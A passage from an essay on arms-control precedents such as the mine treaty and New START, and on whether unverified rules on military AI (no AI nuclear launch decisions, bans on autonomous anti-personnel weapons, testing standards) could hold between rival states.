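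The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The five countries that left did so openly, although they could have tried to build up stocks in secret. The treaty therefore seems to have discouraged cheating, but it did not keep these countries from leaving once their governments came to think they needed the banned weapons. Their main worry was a neighbour that had never accepted the ban.

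Russia also opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the countries on its border would face the same choice. But a state that left an AI agreement could install the forbidden software the same day, whereas Finland will need until 2028 to begin making mines.

### New START

Inspections can't preserve an agreement that a government no longer wants. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over 15 years and sent inspectors to each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

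Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits, according to The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they still kept to those limits. One of the world's most closely verified treaties therefore relied largely on promises for its last three years. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

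Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Donald Trump did not formally respond, and instead called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". An American official, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when China was building up its forces without limits. Better inspections of Russia would not have resolved that objection, because it was about China.

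The loss of verification still matters, because verification can keep governments that both want a limit from adding weapons in the mistaken belief that the other is doing so. Pavel Podvig, a UNIDIR researcher quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, called the loss of transparency "the real loss". In the same report, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned that the United States and Russia might now each assume the worst and add hundreds of warheads out of fear that the other was doing the same.

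No successor has appeared. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought, but announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

### Does an unverified rule bind only the honest?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty on AI would restrain the United States but not China. In their view, American law would make American companies and officials obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did, so the treaty would slow only the United States, the country that was ahead. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign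 without any change that an inspector could see. They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible.

The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this argument well. But Gray's general claim is too strong, because the same Soviet government scrapped a whole class of missiles under the INF Treaty. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that China would cheat comes largely from its record on trade agreements. They also argue against limits on AI as a whole, which would be much broader than a ban on one kind of weapon. Péczeli (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but should not try to limit their development.

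Supporters of unverified rules think they can work by making a practice disreputable. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) compares this with the taboo on nuclear weapons and suggests that dangerous uses of AI could acquire a similar stigma. Such rules can also affect countries that reject them. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, but its last manufacturer of these weapons, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. The mine treaty forbids its members to help anyone else lay mines, so an American general planning an operation with European allies had to take their obligations into account.

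An AI treaty could give companies and allies similar grounds to refuse. If one had existed during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, the company could have cited it as well as its own policy, although the treaty would probably not have given it much legal protection if the United States had not joined.

Stigma has limits in democracies too, as when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. But the sceptics' better reply is that stigma works through shareholders, journalists, parliaments and allies, so governments that have to deal with all four will feel it more. This is roughly Dodge and Hochberg's complaint. An unverified rule might bind democracies more tightly than other states. The two sides disagree less about that than about whether the tighter constraint would put democracies in danger, which depends on the rule.

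### Three possible rules

The table assesses three rules that states might adopt against the features from the survey and the test suggested by the germ weapons case. The entries are rough judgements.

| | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | No autonomous weapons that target people | A required level of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revulsion at a breach | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Military cost of obeying | Low | High when the enemy jams radio links | Low in peacetime, high in a war |
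| Simple line | Yes, for the final decision | Fairly, if the rule covers weapons designed for this | On paper |
| States needed | Nine | Dozens | Every state that uses the weapons |
| Visibility of a breach | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Danger to an honest state if a rival cheats | An accidental launch, which copying the rival would not prevent | Possibly defeat in battle | Small |

The nuclear rule could probably survive without inspections. The American and Chinese presidents have already endorsed a version of it, and a state's reason to obey it does not depend on what others do. If Russia secretly let a machine decide on a launch, the United States would be in more danger, but it would gain nothing by doing the same. A government also has little reason to automate retaliation in secret, because a threat deters only those who know about it. The exception is a government that fears losing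 its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case, though it reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

The same argument does not apply to the software that warns of an attack or advises the president. Militaries want that software to be fast, outsiders cannot see it, and nobody has a simple limit to propose. A rule covering it would need some form of inspection, and these systems are among the most secret.

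A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might last for years in peacetime. It could keep such weapons out of most countries' arsenals and police forces, and make it harder to sell them openly. Scharre and Lamberth think that bans are easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon, and that they last better if they concern its intended purpose rather than technical details. This favours acting early and, like the laser protocol, wording the ban around the weapon's intended purpose.

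In a long war between well-armed states, the ban would probably break down, as the submarine rules did. Obeying it would put an army at a disadvantage whenever a link to an operator failed, and the army could not reliably tell whether its enemy was obeying too. If one in 100 approved strikes looked unapproved, an army that made 1,000 lawful strikes a month would appear to break the rule ten times, and each apparent breach would give its enemy a reason to stop obeying. Banning a whole class of small armed drones would make breaches easier to see, but armies that rely on those drones would not accept it.

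Without inspections, a testing standard is the least protected of the three against violation. Armies would do some testing even without an agreement, since an unreliable drone wastes money and may attack their own troops. An agreement is needed for the extra testing that mainly protects foreign civilians, but little would pressure armies to do it. Few people would campaign against an army for running 2,000 trials instead of 3,000, and no enemy would retaliate. A general who needs the drone next week could skip months of trials without anyone outside the ministry finding out.
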